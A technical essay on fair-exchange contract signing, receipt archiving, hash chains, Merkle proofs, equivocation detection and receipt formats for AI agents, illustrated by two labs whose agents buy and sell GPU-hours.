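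Abuse-freeness stops Lab A from proving its advantage but doesn't remove the advantage. Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues proved in *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage* that in any fair, timely and optimistic protocol, a signer who waits before calling the third party at some point gives the other signer control over the outcome. Their example is a stockbroker who commits to sell shares at a set price and gets the buyer's commitment in return. While the buyer waits for her next message, she looks for shares at a lower price. If she can't make a profit, she aborts, telling the third party that the buyer never replied.

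Lab A could do the same with Lab B's commitment at $2.10. If the price fell to $1.90 while Lab B was waiting, Lab A could abort and buy elsewhere. Lab B can shorten this window by calling the third party sooner, but then it loses some of the benefit of an optimistic protocol.

### Managing without a dedicated third party

*Gradual release* does not assume that a signature is worthless until it is complete. Each lab encrypts its signature, and they take turns revealing their keys one bit at a time. If Lab B stops, it is at most one bit ahead, and both labs can find the remaining bits by trial and error. Onieva and colleagues note that this is fair only if both sides have the same computing power. Suppose each lab still needs 50 bits. If Lab B can try a trillion combinations a second, it needs at most 19 minutes. If Lab A is a thousand times slower, it may need 13 days, by which time the price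 will probably have changed. Lab B sells GPU time, so it may well have more computing power to spare. Gradual release also needs many messages, and a lab that stops hearing from the other can't tell whether the exchange is over.

The arbitrator may need new rules as well. PRISM's *Contract signing* describes a 1985 protocol by Even, Goldreich and Lempel in which each lab holds pairs of secrets. Lab A is committed once Lab B knows both secrets in any one of Lab A's pairs. An arbitrator would have to accept knowledge of both secrets in a pair as equivalent to a signature.

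*Probabilistic signing* lets the labs gradually raise the chance that the contract is valid from 0 to 1. If each message raises it by one percentage point, neither lab is ever more than about one point ahead. On a deal that has moved $2,000 in Lab B's favour, that lead is worth only $20, but the exchange takes about 100 messages. Reducing the lead to $2 would take about 1,000. Chatterjee and Raman dismiss the early probabilistic protocols as impractical because they need so many messages. Garay and colleagues point out that in the first such scheme, the third party also had to detect that the exchange had stopped, and there was a real chance that only one party could finalise the contract. An exchange that stops partway could also leave the labs with a contract that has, for example, a 37% chance of being valid, which few companies would want.

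*A plain time limit* costs almost nothing, and the GPU-hours agreement already has one. It limits Lab B's free option to an hour but doesn't remove it, and it creates a new argument about whether Lab B signed in time. Lab B could sign weeks later and write 15:03 on the acceptance. It could also send an acceptance at 15:04 that Lab A claims to have received at 15:06. Pagnia and colleagues note that nobody but the receiver knows when an item really arrived. The labs could agree that an acceptance counts only if an outsider records it by 15:05 and gives it to Lab A on request, but then they have a third party again. (InterSnap, a protocol for archiving receipts in ledger snapshots, also uses a time limit.)

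Asokan and colleagues object that a long time limit keeps one side waiting, while a short one exposes the other to cheating. Zhou and colleagues give an example of the second problem. In some protocols, only the sender can call the third party, and the sender may not manage to do so if the limit is too short.

A shared ledger can act as the third party if the agreement's terms make it binding only once both signatures are in the ledger. Neither lab can then later produce an acceptance it had kept secret, and both can retrieve the same evidence. But if everyone can read the ledger immediately, the lab that posts first still lets the other choose whether and when to complete the agreement. To prevent this, the ledger's operator has to withhold the first signature until the second arrives, as an ordinary third party would.

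According to Pagnia and colleagues, a third party has to be trustworthy and available. They conjecture that, at a minimum, its records must survive a crash and it must eventually answer every request. Lab A couldn't trust a ledger that Lab B runs, because Lab B could read Lab A's signature and delay publishing its own. A ledger run by several companies is better if the labs trust enough of them. Labs that can't agree on a single arbiter might also appoint several, which *Optimistic Fair Exchange with Multiple Arbiters* (2010) examines.

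### What changes between software agents

The free option is less valuable between agents because they can act faster than people. A person might wait until the next morning to call the third party, but Lab B's agent can do it after two seconds, and the price of a GPU-hour rarely moves much in that time. Agents can also easily exchange 1,000 messages, so probabilistic signing is less impractical for them than it was for people.

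But small advantages add up when agents make many deals. If Lab A's agent gains an average of $2 per exchange by aborting whenever the price moves in its favor, it gains $20,000 over 10,000 exchanges. Lab B could look for this by comparing the aborts with price changes. The labs could also agree on a fee for each abort, although an agent would then also pay for aborts caused by a faulty connection.

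Impatient agents may overload the third party. If a million exchanges take place each day and 1% of them run over a two-second limit, the third party receives 10,000 requests a day. A longer limit would reduce the load but give the other side more time to watch the market.

Running several exchanges at once creates two further problems. Lab A's agent could open exchanges with five sellers, collect commitments from all of them and complete only the cheapest. It could also open two exchanges in case one fails and end up bound by both. If both sellers resolve, Lab A owes about $42,000 for 20,000 hours, even though each purchase was within its $25,000 limit. The agent should count every open exchange against its total budget until it has a signed contract or an abort certificate that the other side can no longer override.

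Making the agents faster doesn't change the impossibility result, because one of them still gets a complete signature first. For a $21,000 deal between two companies that can sue each other, the best choice is probably a signed offer that expires after a few seconds, with a third party recording the acceptance. An optimistic protocol makes more sense for larger deals, or when a few seconds of control over the outcome could be worth thousands of dollars.

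## Archiving signed receipts in ledger snapshots

After a successful exchange, each lab holds the other's signature on the agreement at $2.10. If a server failure destroys Lab A's files, Lab B can deny the price and Lab A has no evidence to the contrary. *Auditable Ledger Snapshot for Non-Repudiable Cross-Blockchain Communication* (Sengupta, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) presents InterSnap, a protocol designed for this problem. It saves signed receipts in ledger snapshots and gives copies to an outside auditor.

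### How InterSnap works

InterSnap connects two permissioned blockchains, which are shared ledgers that only approved members can use. The members' servers, called peers, keep copies of their own network's ledger and sign the entries they accept. Neither network can read the other's ledger. Suppose that Lab A records its deals on a ledger with nine peers and Lab B uses a different ledger. They would archive the GPU-hours order like this:

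1. A peer on Lab A's network proposes the order. At least two thirds of the peers, or six of the nine, have to endorse it with their signatures.
2. Lab A's network sends the order and the endorsements to Lab B's network.
3. Lab B's peers check the signatures. If enough of them accept the order, they sign a receipt and send it back.
4. If the receipt arrives within a time limit, the pair is complete and both ledgers record it. Otherwise, the software marks the pair as incomplete and ignores it from then on.
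5. One peer on each network makes a snapshot that includes the order, the receipt and all the signatures. InterSnap picks a peer with the longest copy of the ledger, because a peer that has fallen behind might miss recent entries.
6. The peer compresses the snapshot, encrypts it with a new random key and uploads it to IPFS, a storage system that finds files by their hashes.
7. Each network sends the auditor the hash and the key, encrypted so that only the auditor can read them.

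The file's address in IPFS is *H*(*E<sub>k</sub>*(*S*)), where *S* is the snapshot and *E<sub>k</sub>* is encryption with the key *k*. The auditor would therefore notice any later change to the snapshot, but the address doesn't show that the snapshot was accurate when the peer made it. The two-thirds rule doesn't show this either if one lab runs all nine peers.

A snapshot contains the network's transaction history and membership details, so an auditor settling a $5,000 dispute could also read Lab A's deals with everyone else. The labs could limit this by keeping a separate ledger for their dealings with each other.

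InterSnap extends the snapshot feature of Hyperledger Fabric, open-source software for permissioned ledgers. Fabric's ordinary snapshots help new peers join quickly, but they make poor evidence. According to Hyperledger Fabric's *Taking ledger snapshots and using them to join channels*, they contain the latest value of each item and the identifiers of past transactions, but not the past transactions themselves. If the labs had changed a stored price from $2.10 to $2.60, the snapshot would contain only $2.60. If they had stored the price as private data, it would contain only a hash of the price. InterSnap therefore has to add the receipts and endorsements to its snapshots.

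### Which failures InterSnap covers

Sengupta and colleagues assume that fewer than a third of a network's peers malfunction or cheat the rest of their own network. With nine peers, that means two at most. But all of a network's peers may work together against the other network, and the paper considers three ways in which an agreement can then go wrong:

- Lab B's network denies an agreement that it accepted.
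- Lab B's network loses its records and honestly can't confirm what it owes.
- Lab B's network loses its records, and Lab A's network takes advantage by inventing a debt.

Signatures already give Lab B some protection against an invented debt. Lab A's peers can endorse a false order, but they can't forge Lab B's signed receipt. Lab B can ask to see that receipt even if it has lost all its own records.

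The archive helps more when Lab A presents a genuine agreement that is out of date. Suppose Lab B has supplied all 10,000 hours and then loses Lab A's signed confirmation of delivery. Lab A could show the agreement, with Lab B's real signature, and demand the hours again. If the auditor has a copy of the confirmation, this doesn't work.

InterSnap also assumes that the IPFS storage survives when a ledger fails and that the auditor is honest. The first assumption is reasonable only if the copies are on different machines, preferably ones that belong to someone else. For the auditor, the paper suggests a separate network of reputable organisations, such as audit firms. It acknowledges that an auditor could collude with one side and leaves a decentralised replacement to future work.

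### How long an agreement waits for a snapshot

InterSnap makes a new snapshot after the ledger has grown by a set number of blocks, which are batches of transactions:

Δ = *G* × *T*

Here *G* is the average number of blocks the network adds per hour, and *T* is a number of hours the operator chooses. Every *h* hours, the software checks whether the ledger has grown by at least Δ blocks since the last snapshot.

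At 50 blocks an hour and *T* = 24, a snapshot requires 1,200 new blocks, which take a day. If traffic then falls to 10 blocks an hour, 1,200 blocks take 120 hours, or five days. The periodic check can add up to six hours if *h* = 6. InterSnap's algorithm sets Δ once, when it starts. An operator who noticed the drop in traffic could recalculate Δ as 240 blocks and get daily snapshots again. If traffic stopped completely, there would never be another snapshot, even if the last block contained a valuable contract.

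Suppose the labs sign their agreement on 12 June at 14:05, just after a snapshot, and traffic is slow. The agreement won't enter Lab A's archive until the afternoon of 17 June. If Lab B denies the deal on 15 June, the auditor searches the archive and finds nothing. Under InterSnap's rules, a claim that is absent from the archive is "refuted without any further disputes". Lab A would lose even if it had a valid receipt on its own server. (Lab B's network also sends snapshots to the auditor, and one of them might include the agreement sooner. But Lab A shouldn't have to depend on Lab B for evidence against Lab B.)

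The auditor could avoid this injustice by treating a missing entry as inconclusive and examining any signed receipt that Lab A presents. That wouldn't help if Lab A's server had failed in the meantime, so the snapshot schedule should change too. A simple fix would be to take a snapshot after 1,200 blocks or one hour after the oldest unarchived receipt, whichever comes first. Lab A could also send the auditor each receipt as soon as it arrives, since a receipt is tiny compared with a copy of the ledger.

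Other ledger software also schedules snapshots by activity instead of time. Microsoft's *Ledger and Snapshots* explains that its Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) takes one snapshot every 10,000 transactions by default. A ledger with 100 transactions a day would go more than three months between snapshots. CCF members can also propose an immediate snapshot, which two labs could do after an unusually large deal.

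### What the tests measured

Sengupta and colleagues built a prototype with two Fabric networks and ran it on eight machines, some in their own laboratory and some in the cloud. It was fast:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Encrypting a snapshot with 12,000 transactions | Under 0.6 seconds |
| Encrypting it and saving it to IPFS | Under 1 second |
| Snapshots per minute | Just over 100 (median) |
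| Extra time compared with an ordinary Fabric snapshot | About 0.2 seconds |
| Extra time to restore a failed peer from IPFS instead of local storage | About 1 second |
| One-hour run of the whole system | About 900 transactions, 99.33% successful |

These results suggest that a network doesn't need to leave five days between snapshots to save computing time, since one that can make 100 a minute can also make one an hour. However, a Fabric peer can't add blocks to the ledger while it makes a snapshot, and according to Hyperledger Fabric's documentation, organisations are expected to take snapshots only when they need them. The documentation also suggests setting aside a peer for snapshots so that the others can carry on as usual.

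A success rate of 99.33% on 900 transactions means about six failed, which the paper attributes mainly to network timeouts and faulty data. This is a good result for a prototype, but the load was light, at one transaction every four seconds. If a timeout delays a receipt past its limit, InterSnap treats the agreement as incomplete, so agents that made 10,000 deals a day might have to repeat 67 of them at this failure rate.

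The paper says InterSnap can recover from malicious attacks, but its experiments show only that a failed peer can recover its data and that archives can move between networks. None of the tests included a dispute, so no network denied a receipt or invented a debt, and no auditor had to reach a verdict from the archive.

### A receipt that Lab B never sends

The paper supports its claim of non-repudiation with a short proof instead. It supposes that Lab B's network tries to deny receiving an order and considers two cases:

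- A valid receipt is in the archive. The denial then contradicts Lab B's own signatures.
- Lab B's network never issued a receipt. The pair is then incomplete, so Lab A can't claim that Lab B acknowledged the order, and there is nothing for Lab B to deny.

The argument about an archived receipt is sound as long as nobody has stolen Lab B's keys. The argument about a missing receipt is true only in the narrow sense that Lab B can't deny a receipt it never signed. Lab B can still receive Lab A's signed order and withhold the receipt, which gives it the same free option as a lab that signs second. InterSnap's time limit only shortens that option.

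For assets that exist on a ledger, such as digital tokens, the prototype uses a lock to treat the transfer and its receipt as a single step. The lock can't make Lab B forget a confidential price, and it can't give back any GPU-hours Lab B has already supplied.

The proof covers only two cases, an archived receipt and no receipt at all, so it also leaves out receipts that exist but aren't in the archive. If Lab B signs a receipt in time but it arrives a second late, Lab B holds a signed receipt for an order that Lab A's network has marked as incomplete. A receipt might also arrive on time and then wait five days for a snapshot.

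Better engineering can close the archiving gap, but a withheld receipt is a more basic problem. *A Survey on Blockchain Interoperability* (2020) reports a proof that correct communication between ledgers is as hard as fair exchange, and therefore needs a trusted third party if participants may misbehave. InterSnap's trusted third party is an auditor that examines archives only after a dispute has started, when it is too late to complete the exchange. If Lab A sent its orders through the auditor, the auditor could at least testify that it delivered an order and that Lab B didn't reply before the deadline.

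### Replacing the history with a signed balance

InterSnap's archive grows with every deal. In some older designs, the parties sign a new statement of the account each time it changes, so they can discard most of their history.

These designs build on an idea in *Triple Entry Accounting* (Grigg, 2005). In double-entry bookkeeping, a company records each transaction in two places, so that an error or fraud usually leaves a mismatch. Grigg added a signed receipt that the company shares with its customers. To pay Bob, Alice signs an instruction and sends it to the issuer, which runs the accounts. The issuer makes the transfer, copies her signed instruction into a receipt, signs the whole receipt and sends it to both of them. All three parties then have the same record, and nobody needs the earlier messages. The receipt also includes a hash of the contract that sets out the issuer's promises.

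Grigg mainly wanted to protect customers from fraud by the issuer's own staff, who could otherwise edit the books. He left the problem of lost receipts to future research. Dogru applies the same idea to software agents that spend money and compares their signed receipts with an outside record of payments.

Truledger, a payment system, also has the customer and the server sign every new balance. St. Clair's *Truledger in Plain English* gives the example of Sue, who sends Bob 50 tokens and pays a refundable fee of 2. She signs a statement that her balance is now 1,025 tokens, and the server countersigns it. Once Bob has accepted the payment, Sue gets her fee back, and she and the server sign a new balance of 1,027. The server can't change her balance without her signature, and it can delete a trade's history after the trade closes.

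The labs could do the same if they traded often. Suppose Lab A has a prepaid account of $100,000 with Lab B. After the GPU-hours purchase, both agents sign a statement that the balance is $79,000. If Lab B later claims that the price was $2.60, the balance should have been $74,000, but Lab B has no statement of that balance with Lab A's signature. An arbitrator could determine the account balance without seeing the original agreement.

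Cheques make this harder because people can cash them in any order, or try to cash one twice. St. Clair expected that Truledger would have to keep its history permanently if it offered cheques that never expired. Open Transactions' *Triple-Signed Receipts* describes a way to avoid this by listing the numbers of the cheques still open in every signed balance. Suppose Alice writes cheque 45 and Bob cashes it. When Alice accepts the charge, she signs a new balance without 45 on the list. If a dishonest server charges her for the cheque again, she can show the newer balance, which the server has also signed. For the labs, the list could contain orders that Lab B hasn't delivered yet.

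The party with the newest receipt wins any dispute under this system, so losing that receipt can be expensive. If Lab B's server loses the receipt for $79,000, Lab A can present the older one for $100,000 and claim the difference. The labs still need an outside archive, but it only has to hold the latest receipt. The receipts should also be numbered in order, so that the arbitrator can tell which is newer.

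A signed balance can't force anyone to cooperate. If Lab A refuses to sign after a purchase, the account stays at the old balance and Lab B has to prove the charge with the order. Similarly, when a cheque is unaccepted in Open Transactions, the server keeps the signed cheque and the old balance until the customer signs a new balance.

A balance also contains very little information about the deal behind it. A fall of $21,000 could be payment for 10,000 hours at $2.10 or 8,000 hours at $2.625. If the labs delete the agreement and Lab B delivers only 8,000 hours, Lab A can prove what it paid but not how many hours it was owed.

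Saving storage is no longer a good reason to take that risk. St. Clair put a typical Truledger file at about 8 kilobytes, most of it signatures. If two agents made 1,000 deals a day and kept one such file per deal, the files would take up about 3 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory card. The labs might still want to delete records of old deals for privacy, and a signed balance is quicker to check than a year of receipts. They would probably have to write their own software, since Truledger's code was last changed in June 2018, according to ecosyste.ms.

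### Receipts that expose a dishonest ledger

The labs might instead use a ledger that several companies run together. Lab B then couldn't change an entry alone, but it might persuade some of the other companies to help. In *IA-CCF*, Shamis, Pietzuch and colleagues (2022) built a ledger whose receipts let an outsider work out who took part in such a change.

The ledger has *N* replicas, which are servers that each hold a full copy of it. It works correctly if at most *f* replicas misbehave, where *f* is the largest whole number below *N*/3. A valid receipt needs signatures from *N* − *f* replicas, so any two valid receipts have at least *N* − 2*f* signers in common, which is always at least *f* + 1.

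For example, suppose Lab A, Lab B, Company C and Company D run one replica each, so *f* = 1 and a receipt needs three signatures. Lab A has a receipt that records a price of 210 cents at position 512 in the ledger, signed by Lab A, Lab B and Company C. Lab B later produces a receipt that records a price of 260 cents at the same position, signed by Lab B, Company C and Company D. Lab B and Company C signed both receipts, which in the simplest case is enough to blame them. But the replicas take turns to lead, and if the leader changed between the two receipts, the auditor also has to check what each replica signed during the change.

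Some contradictions are less obvious. The paper's example is a receipt for a deposit of $1 million, followed by a receipt for a later balance that doesn't include the money. An auditor would resolve it as follows:

1. The auditor checks the signatures on both receipts.
2. An enforcer, such as a court or an arbitrator, orders the companies to hand over the relevant part of the ledger. A company that misses the deadline pays a penalty.
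3. The auditor checks that the receipts match the ledger and repeats the transactions to see whether the results are correct.
4. If they aren't, the auditor sends the enforcer the contradictory evidence with the signatures of the replicas responsible.

This works even if every replica is dishonest, because the replicas can rewrite their ledger but can't change a receipt that Lab A already has. Companies whose replicas behave correctly face no penalty as long as they hand over their data. All the companies running replicas need to agree to the penalties beforehand in an ordinary contract.

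Issuing receipts slowed IA-CCF by only about 7%. With four replicas, it processed 47,841 transactions a second, compared with 51,209 without receipts. In the recommended setup, it also saved a checkpoint about every ten minutes, so the enforcer would have to repeat at most about ten minutes of transactions.

However, IA-CCF, like InterSnap, doesn't blame a replica for failing to return a receipt. If Lab A never gets one, it may have nothing to compare with Lab B's version. Shamis and colleagues suggest sending requests through the enforcer, which could check whether replicas meet the deadline, but they leave the details to future work.

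IA-CCF is also only a prototype. It extends CCF, which Microsoft uses in commercial services (Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023, *Confidential Consortium Framework*). CCF keeps working when some servers crash, but it relies on special hardware to stop server owners from tampering with the software. Each CCF receipt contains a signature on a hash that depends on every ledger entry so far, and the few other hashes needed to link a particular entry to it. A receipt can prove that the agreement was at a certain position in the ledger, but if someone defeats the hardware, the receipt doesn't identify the companies responsible.

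### One agreement or a running account

For a single purchase, the best choice is an archive of complete receipts like InterSnap's, because the dispute may concern any of the terms. Within seconds of the exchange, each lab could send the signed agreement and the other's receipt to an auditor they both trust, so they wouldn't need two blockchains. IA-CCF would add little, since Lab B's signature already binds it to the terms, and few companies would set up a shared ledger and a contract on penalties for a $21,000 order.

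Countersigned balances are better for a running account with hundreds of small purchases, where the usual question is how much one lab owes the other. IA-CCF also makes more sense there if several companies share the ledger and the main worry is that some of them might rewrite it together. The labs should still keep each agreement until Lab B has delivered the hours and the complaint period has ended.

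The labs could combine the two approaches by sending the auditor every agreement as they sign it and a countersigned balance every evening. If they later disagreed about the account, the arbitrator could start from the last balance both had signed and examine only the agreements made since.

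## Detecting missing entries and conflicting copies

The arbitrator can rely on those agreements only if nobody has left one out. Suppose Lab B presents 40 signed documents from June. The signatures show that nobody has changed these documents, but not that there were only 40. Lab B might have removed a 41st, such as an amendment that cut a price, and Lab A would struggle to prove this if it had lost its own copy.

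### What a hash chain reveals

In a hash chain, each record contains the hash of the record before it. Suppose Lab B's log of the GPU-hours deal has five records:

1. Lab A's order
2. Lab B's acceptance at $2.10
3. Delivery of 6,000 hours
4. Delivery of 4,000 hours
5. A credit note for $1,000, because some of the machines were faulty

If Lab B deletes record 3, record 4 still contains the hash of the missing record. That hash doesn't match record 2, so anyone who checks the chain will find the break. But if Lab B deletes record 5, no other record refers to it, and the four that remain form a valid chain. In *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, Farley (2026) considers this the omission most worth guarding against, because the record an operator wants to hide is usually the latest one.

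Lab B could also delete record 3 and then rebuild and re-sign records 4 and 5, since it has the key. Lab A can detect this only if it kept something from the old chain.

Lab A could keep a checkpoint from Lab B, which is a signed statement of how many records the chain has and the hash of the last one. If Lab A has a checkpoint for five records, Lab B can't pass off four as the whole chain. Farley points out that whoever deletes the records can also delete a checkpoint stored next to them, so the checkpoint has to be somewhere Lab B can't reach.

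A checkpoint for five records is compatible with a chain of eight if the fifth record has the right hash. If it doesn't, Toraman says the checker should report a conflict without naming a cause, because Lab B might have deleted records, signed two different histories or made a mistake. The checker also has to verify the signature on the checkpoint, because otherwise Lab A could invent a checkpoint for six records and accuse Lab B of hiding one.

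Long hash chains are slow to check. Toraman requires the complete chain from the first record, so Lab A would have to download about a gigabyte to check a single agreement in a log of a million 1-kilobyte records.

### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree makes this check much smaller. The log's operator hashes every record, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair and repeats this until only one hash is left, called the root. For a log of eight records, where *h*<sub>1</sub> is the hash of record 1 and *h*<sub>1–2</sub> is the hash of *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> together, the last steps are:

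- *h*<sub>1–4</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>1–2</sub>, *h*<sub>3–4</sub>)
- *h*<sub>5–8</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>5–6</sub>, *h*<sub>7–8</sub>)
- root = *H*(*h*<sub>1–4</sub>, *h*<sub>5–8</sub>)

A change to any record changes the root. The operator signs the root and the number of records as a checkpoint.

An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the tree. Suppose the agreement is record 6. Lab A can compute *h*<sub>6</sub> from its own copy, so the operator only needs to send *h*<sub>5</sub>, *h*<sub>7–8</sub> and *h*<sub>1–4</sub>. Lab A combines them with *h*<sub>6</sub> in order and checks that the result equals the signed root. Each extra hash doubles the number of records the tree can hold, so eight records need three hashes and a million need about 20. At 32 bytes per hash, that is 640 bytes instead of a gigabyte.

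A consistency proof shows that a log has grown without any change to its older records. Suppose Lab A saved the signed root when the log had six records, which was *H*(*h*<sub>1–4</sub>, *h*<sub>5–6</sub>). The log now has eight records, and the operator sends *h*<sub>1–4</sub>, *h*<sub>5–6</sub> and *h*<sub>7–8</sub>. Lab A uses the first two hashes to recompute the old root and all three to recompute the new one. If both results are correct, the first six records are unchanged. For a million records, this proof also takes about 20 hashes.

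Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, relies on these proofs. Under the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), anyone who has a signed timestamp from a log can later demand an inclusion proof, and if the log's operator can't provide one, that is evidence that the log isn't working correctly. Similarly, if Lab B signs a receipt for a record and later can't prove that the record is in its log, Lab A could use the receipt as evidence against Lab B.

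### Showing each reader a different log

Lab B can produce all of these proofs and still keep two versions of the log, showing each to different readers. This is called equivocation.

Suppose Lab B runs the log, and Lab A's signed order says "we accept the offer in record 6" without repeating the price. Lab B signs its own offers, so it can write two of them:

| | Log shown to Lab A | Log shown to the arbitrator |
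|---|---|---|
| Record 6 | Offer at $2.10 | Offer at $2.60 |
| Inclusion proof for record 6 | Valid | Valid |
| Signed root for eight records | Begins 4f1c | Begins b93e |

Each log is internally consistent and has valid signatures, so an arbitrator who saw only the second one would probably rule for Lab B. But a log of eight records can have only one root. If Lab A saved the signed root it received, the arbitrator can compare it with the second log's root and see that Lab B signed two conflicting versions.

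Lab A could have prevented this by including the price, or a hash of the offer, in its order. Lab B could still issue conflicting versions of documents that only it signs, such as credit notes and delivery reports.

The simplest way to catch equivocation is for readers to compare checkpoints. Lab A and its auditor could send each other the latest signed root every day. If the roots cover the same number of records, they should be identical. If they cover different numbers, either reader can ask Lab B for a consistency proof between them, which Lab B can't produce if the logs have diverged. This fails if nobody compares the roots. An arbitrator appointed after the dispute starts has no old roots, so the comparison depends on what Lab A kept.

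Witnesses make the comparison automatic. A witness is an independent party that asks for a consistency proof each time the log grows and signs the new root only if the proof shows that it extends the last root the witness signed. If Lab A and the arbitrator both require the witness's signature, Lab B can't show them different roots for the same eight records unless the witness helps.

The labs can require several witnesses in case one is dishonest. If there are *n* witnesses and a root needs signatures from *k* of them, at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses must sign both versions for Lab B to get both accepted. If three of five witnesses must sign, one dishonest witness is enough. If four of five must sign, Lab B needs three dishonest witnesses, but the log stops whenever two witnesses are offline. The formula doesn't help if Lab B secretly owns several of the witnesses.

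A witness's signature may not prove that a record is in the log. In Dogru's protocol, the basic witness receipt shows only that the witness signed for a particular hash, so the checker also needs an inclusion proof. A witness can reveal that Lab B left a checkpoint out of its evidence, but only if someone can produce the checkpoint, because a hash alone doesn't show whose checkpoint it came from.

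Witnesses don't necessarily read the records, so a monitor checks them for anything unexpected, such as an order in Lab A's name that Lab A never sent. A false record can stay in a consistent log for years if nobody monitors it. The monitor also has to compare its roots with other readers' roots, because Lab B could otherwise show it a version of the log without the false record.

Toraman stresses that an inclusion proof covers only the version of the log that the log's operator chose to show. An arbitrator who gets the proof from Lab B and contacts no one else can't tell from it whether a second version exists.

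### What a SCITT receipt proves

The labs could avoid Lab B's log by using an outside one. SCITT, which stands for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust, is a standard design for such logs. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, set it out in RFC 9943, which the IETF approved and published in June 2026. They wrote it for statements about software, such as lists of components, but the log's operator doesn't need to understand what it records. Lab A would use it like this:

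1. Lab A signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service, which runs the log.
2. The service checks Lab A's signature and whether the statement meets the service's registration policy, which is itself in the log.
3. The service adds the statement to the log.
4. The service returns a receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof. Anyone with the service's public key can check it offline.

The receipt proves that the service registered this statement after checking the signature. It doesn't prove that the statement is true, and Birkholz and colleagues say that registration proves only that the issuer produced the statement. An issuer can register some statements and withhold others. The order of the log also doesn't have to match the order of signing. If Lab B signed two amendments, it could register the older one last, so the labs still need the "Replaces" field.

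A SCITT statement has only one issuer, so two labs can record an agreement by putting it and both their signatures inside a statement that either of them submits. The service is only required to check the signature on the submitted statement. The labs would need a service whose policy also requires checking the two signatures inside, or they could leave that check to the arbitrator. They can keep the price private by encrypting the statement or putting only a hash in it.

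SCITT can also help with the missing amendment. Every SCITT statement has a subject, and the labs could use the agreement number as the subject of every document about the deal. An arbitrator with access to the log could then list all the documents registered under that number. The master agreement could also say that an amendment has no effect until someone registers it under the number, so it would not matter whether Lab B had hidden an unregistered one.

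This still depends on the arbitrator and the labs seeing the same log. Birkholz and colleagues require logs to prevent equivocation but leave the method to each log's design. They also accept that a service can be compromised. The labs can register the same statement with two independent services, so that Lab B would have to corrupt both.

### Receipt formats for AI agents

In 2026, several people proposed standard formats for recording what AI agents do. The proposals below are individual Internet-Drafts without IETF endorsement, and each expires after six months unless someone updates it.

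For a dispute between two labs, the main difference between these proposals is who signs. The receipts that Farley and Toraman propose need a signature only from the agent's own side. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) has the user sign an authorisation, which goes into a log before the agent starts, and *counter-sign* (Kumaresan, 2026) has a person authorise a specific action. These two drafts provide better evidence of authority than the receipts do, but the signer is normally on the agent's side of the deal.

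Other drafts allow for a signature from the other side. Dogru makes it optional, as do xkumakichi (2026), in *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)*. Mih (2026), in *Bilateral Attestation of Cross-Organization Agent Actions*, expects both organisations to sign. The authors are fairly frank about the limits:

| Draft | Who signs | What the record doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|
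| Farley | The issuer that decides whether the agent may act | That a permitted action took place |
| Toraman | The issuer on the agent's side | That the agent was right, that its inputs were true or that the action had any physical effect |
| Dogru | The receipt issuer, and optionally the seller | That the spending policy really allowed the payment, for which the issuer's word is the only evidence |
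| xkumakichi | The agent that did the task, and optionally whoever delegated it | That the record is true or that the signers didn't collude |
| Mih | Both organisations | That a party agrees with a record because it acknowledged receiving it |

Both signatures on an entry may come from the same side. In xkumakichi's format, the optional signature comes from whoever delegated the task. If a planning agent at Lab A tells Lab A's purchasing agent to buy GPU-hours from Lab B, both signatures belong to Lab A. Lab B's service doesn't sign, although in other designs the service signs a receipt when it is called. The format would be more useful here if Lab A delegated the task directly to Lab B's agent.

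Mih's draft fits the GPU-hours deal best. Lab A signs a request that names Lab B, the terms and a time limit. Lab B checks the request against its own rules, such as a minimum price, then signs a record of each rule's result and the action it took. Each lab then signs an acknowledgement of the other's record. If Lab B signed "executed" in reply to a request at $2.10, it would have trouble arguing for $2.60. Lab B's record also contains a hash of the rules in force, which has the same purpose as the authorisation hash in the labs' agreement.

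If Lab B refuses to sign, Lab A can register its own half with a note that the exchange failed. The entry shows that Lab A made the request. Because Lab A wrote the note, it is weak evidence that Lab B received the request, unless an independent relay signed a delivery receipt. The draft doesn't yet specify the exact message format, so two labs would have to agree on one before their software could work together.

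### Finding a payment that nobody logged

None of these methods can find a deal that never entered a log. If Lab A's agent makes a payment and creates no receipt, the chain, the tree and the witnesses' signatures will all still pass verification. Someone can detect the omission only by comparing the log with a record from another source. Dogru uses the payment provider's record.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether Lab A's agents logged all their payments in June. The auditor gets a signed list of payments from the provider and the signed receipts from Lab A, then looks for one receipt per payment with the same reference, amount and currency:

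| Reference | Payment record | Receipt | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-101 | $1,200 | $1,200 | Match |
| P-102 | $26,000 | $21,000 | The amounts differ |
| P-103 | $4,000 | None | Nobody logged this payment |
| P-104 | None | $1,500 | The receipt has no payment behind it |

The auditor would see P-102 if Lab B had charged Lab A's account at $2.60 per hour after agreeing to $2.10. The auditor could not have found payment P-103 by checking only the log.

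If two payments of $21,000 have the same reference and there is only one receipt, the auditor compares the totals and reports $21,000 as unaccounted for. Otherwise, an agent could use one receipt to cover both payments. Clocks can differ, so a payment just before midnight on 30 June might have a receipt dated 1 July. The protocol matches the two by reference, and by default it treats unmatched items within five minutes of the relevant edge of the period as unresolved instead of missing.

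Dogru calls the result unconditional only if it meets these conditions:

- The auditor got the payment provider's public key independently, and the signature on the list is valid under that key.
- The auditor stated which account, payment system and period to check, and the list covers them.
- The auditor also got the keys for the receipts, checkpoints and any signed offers independently. Otherwise, someone could forge a receipt to cover P-103.
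- Nobody withheld part of the comparison. For example, an issuer may leave the totals out of its checkpoints for privacy, but the result is then conditional.

If the auditor consults a witness, the witness must also have a record of every checkpoint that Lab A presents. Without a witness, the comparison can still cover every payment on the list, but it doesn't show whether Lab A suppressed a checkpoint.

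Even an unconditional result covers only one account on one payment system for one period. If Lab A's agents can also pay by card, the auditor needs a second list and has to find out from Lab A or another source which accounts exist. The method also fails if the provider and the receipt issuer collude to leave out the same payment. A match doesn't show who received the money unless the provider's list or the signed offer names the recipient.

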